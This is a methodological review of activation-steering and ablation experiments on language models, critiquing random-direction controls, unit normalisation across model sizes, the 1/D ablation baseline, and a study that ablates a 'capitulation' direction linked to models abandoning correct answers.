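In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that even a random direction can shift what a model writes. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning it would change a relationship between characters. They then added the probe's direction to the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, or subtracted it, throughout the time the model was writing a story. Another language model labelled the events. As a control, they added one random direction of equal length, perpendicular to the probe's.

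The steering strength was k times the standard deviation of projections on the probe's direction. With 100 stories per condition, the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at k = 16 (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2) and by 7.8 points at k = 32.

The measured effects therefore depend on the baseline. At k = 16, adding the probe's direction raised the share by 17.1 points relative to no steering and by 23.7 points relative to the random direction. Subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points relative to no steering and by 17.8 points relative to the random direction. All four effects are clear, but the intervals cover variation between stories, not between random directions, and another random direction might have raised the share instead of lowering it.

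Two steps of equal length can also differ in how unusual they are. Logistic regression tends to choose directions along which activations vary little, so a step of 16 standard deviations along such a direction may be only as long as a step of a few standard deviations along a random one.

Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting a vector provides a check that needs no random draws. Half the difference between the two effects measures the part that reverses with the sign, and half their sum measures the part they share, which includes general disruption. The table applies this check to OLMo and to Gemma-4-31B, which Jung and colleagues tested with 30 stories per condition.

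| Model and strength | Adding | Subtracting | Part that reverses | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, k = 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
| OLMo, k = 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | 29.4 | −3.3 |
| Gemma, k = 8 | −11.7 | −13.9 | 1.1 | −12.8 |
| Gemma, k = 16 | −23.7 | −23.7 | 0 | −23.7 |

In OLMo, most of the effect reverses when the direction is subtracted instead of added. In Gemma, nearly all of the effect is the same in both cases, because steering degraded the stories. At k = 8, the labelling model flagged 22 of the 30 stories as degenerate when the direction was added and 29 when it was subtracted. At k = 16, no story contained any events.

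Yet the probe predicted social events about as well in Gemma (average precision 0.673) as in OLMo (0.679). Gemma may not use the direction, or the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer or in the wrong way.

Disruption is harder to notice when it improves the score. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied biases such as a preference for the first option in a list. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, its probes had an average accuracy of 97.8% at distinguishing prompts that encourage a bias from prompts that discourage it. Subtracting the mean difference between these prompts' activations reduced the share of biased responses by 26 to 32%. But random directions also reduced it, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better.

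Directions for one family of biases also worked almost as well on other families. The average change in the bias score was −0.14 within a family and −0.13 across families (p = 0.61). Huang and colleagues conclude that the learned directions capture broad structure related to bias, but this does not explain why random directions worked too.

A simpler explanation is that the interventions made the answers noisier. Without steering, both models chose the first option about 77% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance, so noise that moved their choices towards chance would count as a reduction in bias. Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them would help distinguish the explanations, because a true bias direction should then increase the bias, while disruption should still reduce it. The settings that worked best against judgment biases also lowered Qwen's scores on other benchmarks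 by an average of 19.0 points, which suggests disruption, although Llama lost less than one point.

The search for the best setting may also have exaggerated the reduction. Huang and colleagues tried 31 strengths at three layers for each model, using 100 samples per family of biases. At a bias rate of 50%, the standard error for 100 responses is 5 percentage points. The best of 93 independent settings would typically look about 12 points better than it is, which is close to the whole change of 14 points. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real exaggeration would be smaller. But if the reported reductions come from the same samples as the search, they need to be confirmed on new samples.

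### Steering strength and model size

The choice of units can create a false trend when researchers compare steering across models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* audits 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its main analysis uses five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion.

The researchers built a direction for a concept such as Paris by averaging the activations for a few sentences about it and subtracting the average for neutral sentences. They first added this raw vector with the same coefficient in every model and measured the probability of the concept's first token. Steering appeared to become steadily more effective as models grew. They present this only as a result that an uncorrected method could produce. They cite one systematic comparison across model sizes, which found that steering becomes less effective in larger models.

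The same coefficient did not give the same intervention. The raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the residual norm, so some models received more than twice the relative push of others. The corrected method adds a vector whose length is a chosen fraction c of the norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖w.

The researchers also chose the layer and c for each model using some of their 24 concepts, then tested those choices on the rest. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target concept relative to words for a control, such as Tokyo, instead of measuring the first-token probability.

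With these corrections, steering worked at every size and the trend was no longer significant. The slope was +0.31 per doubling of parameter count, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The researchers note that the interval does not exclude a moderate increase.

That interval understates the uncertainty about a trend across models because it comes from resampling concepts rather than models. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these five averages gives a slope of 0.30, with a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five models that vary this much are too few to establish whether there is a trend.

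#### What caused the original trend

To find the cause, the researchers tested raw and normalised units, each with a layer and strength that were either fixed or chosen on held-out concepts. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend on the log-probability measure. The slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) for raw units with fixed settings and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) for normalised units with chosen settings.

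Raw units alone therefore do not explain the original pattern. The ratio of vector length to norm also goes up and down as models get larger, so it would not by itself produce steady growth. The researchers conclude that correcting any one of the units, the output measure or the settings removes the trend. But all four combinations replaced the first-token probability, so they do not show the effect of correcting only the units or only the settings.

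The output measure could have contributed, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value. Raising a token's log-odds by 1 increases its probability from 0.1% to only 0.27%, but from 10% to 23%. If larger models gave the target token a higher probability before steering, the same change in log-odds would appear as a larger effect in them. The audit does not test this explanation.

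In an appendix, the paper explains the problem with raw units by claiming that the norm grows with model size. This claim also conflicts with the paper's results section, where the norm varies non-monotonically across the Qwen3 models.

#### Choosing the strength

Normalising the length still leaves the strength, c, to be chosen. As c increases, the effect grows and then shrinks because the text becomes incoherent. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, adding the Paris direction at c = 0.2 changed a story's setting to a street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent. At c = 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian". A random direction tested at only one strength might therefore look harmless or destructive, depending on the strength chosen.

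Using the same fixed setting for every model can make success rates appear to decline with model size. At two-thirds of the network's depth and c = 1, the shares of concepts that passed the audit's tests were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. With settings chosen on held-out concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75, and every model used a layer about 80% of the way through.

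A concept passed if its own direction favoured its words, the control concept's direction reversed the effect, and random directions failed to produce it. The audit used only five random directions, so a rank test for one concept could not give a p-value below 1/6. The reversal is more informative because a general disturbance would probably not favour Paris with one vector and Tokyo with the other.

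### Ablation and the 1/D baseline

Random directions are a weaker control in ablation than in steering because ablating them usually removes very little. Ablating w replaces an activation x with x − (w · x)w, so the length of the change is |w · x|. In a model of width 1,024 whose activations have a norm of 40, ablating a random direction typically removes a component of length 40/32 = 1.25. If the average projection on w is 5, ablating w changes the activations four times as much. A researcher can match the size of the change by subtracting a vector of length |w · x| along the random direction.

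Henry's ablation control used the standard comparison with random directions. Across 472 pairs of concept and model, ablating the concept direction reduced the separation between conditions by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The random figure is close to what geometry predicts. Ablating a direction u removes a share cos²(u, Δ) of the squared length of the mean difference Δ. For random directions in D dimensions, this share averages 1/D, with a standard deviation of about √2/D.

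The following table assumes that a concept direction removes 66.3% of the squared length at both widths:

| Width | Average random share | Ratio to random | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.098% | 679 | 480 |
| 8,192 | 0.012% | 5,431 | 3,840 |

The ratio and the z-score both grow eightfold, although the concept direction's effect is unchanged. The z-score for the gap would grow only about 2.8-fold (√8), because the gap depends on the cosine rather than its square. Henry therefore reports the ratio as a description, not an effect size. Dividing the two overall averages gives about 950, but averaging the ratios of individual pairs can give a much larger number, because the pairs with the smallest random effects dominate the average.

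Such tiny random effects also gave eight of the pairs infinite z-scores. The rank avoids this problem, but with ten random directions its p-value can't be lower than 1/11.

Beating random directions by a large margin is weak evidence that the model uses the concept direction, because Henry measures the separation between activations rather than the model's answers. In the earlier example with f₁ and f₂, ablating the unused f₂ would remove half of the squared length of the mean difference. At width 1,024, this would give a z of about 360 without changing the model's answers.

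Random directions also could not answer Henry's question about which layer to ablate. A concept's direction rotates from layer to layer, and Henry proposed ablating at the layer just after a stretch of rotation ends. This layer gave better results than the layer with the greatest separation in 341 of 493 pairs (69%), but better results than control layers at similar depth in only 263 pairs (53%), which is no better than chance. Its advantage came from being later in the network, which a comparison between directions at a single layer would not have shown.

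### Ablating the capitulation directions

Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether directions that passed their validation gate also affected the model's answers. They removed the capitulation direction from the residual stream at every layer and counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objected.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Change in switches, percentage points | 95% interval |
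|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | fail | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | pass | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | pass | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 7B, ablation lowered the rate by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The rate at which the model withdrew its answers also fell, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so more frequent withdrawals do not explain the reduction. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction passes the gate predicts whether the model uses it.

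Three models are weak evidence for that rule. The estimates also do not follow the order of the AUROCs, since the direction that failed the gate reduced switches slightly and the one that barely passed increased them slightly. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction could matter as much as the one in Qwen 7B. Judging from the interval widths, the two effects differ by about one standard error. The difference between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors. However, the software used for ablation made Llama repeat itself in 13% of conversations, with or without the ablation.

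Qwen 14B would have been a useful fourth case. It only narrowly passed the gate, and Aamir and Bin Adil predict that ablation would have no effect there. They postponed the test because of its cost.

The study used the failed direction in Qwen 1.5B as its negative control and did not ablate random directions. Qwen 1.5B differs from Qwen 7B in size, training and baseline behaviour, so this control cannot show how Qwen 7B responds to an arbitrary disturbance of the same magnitude. Individual answers in this task are easily disturbed. In a separate check, running a model at lower numerical precision changed about 10% of the outcome labels.

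The missing control would be to ablate directions fitted to shuffled labels in Qwen 7B, or to subtract random vectors with the same length as the components removed along the capitulation direction. Aamir and Bin Adil also suggest adding the capitulation direction, which should make the model give in more often if the ablation result reflects a real mechanism.
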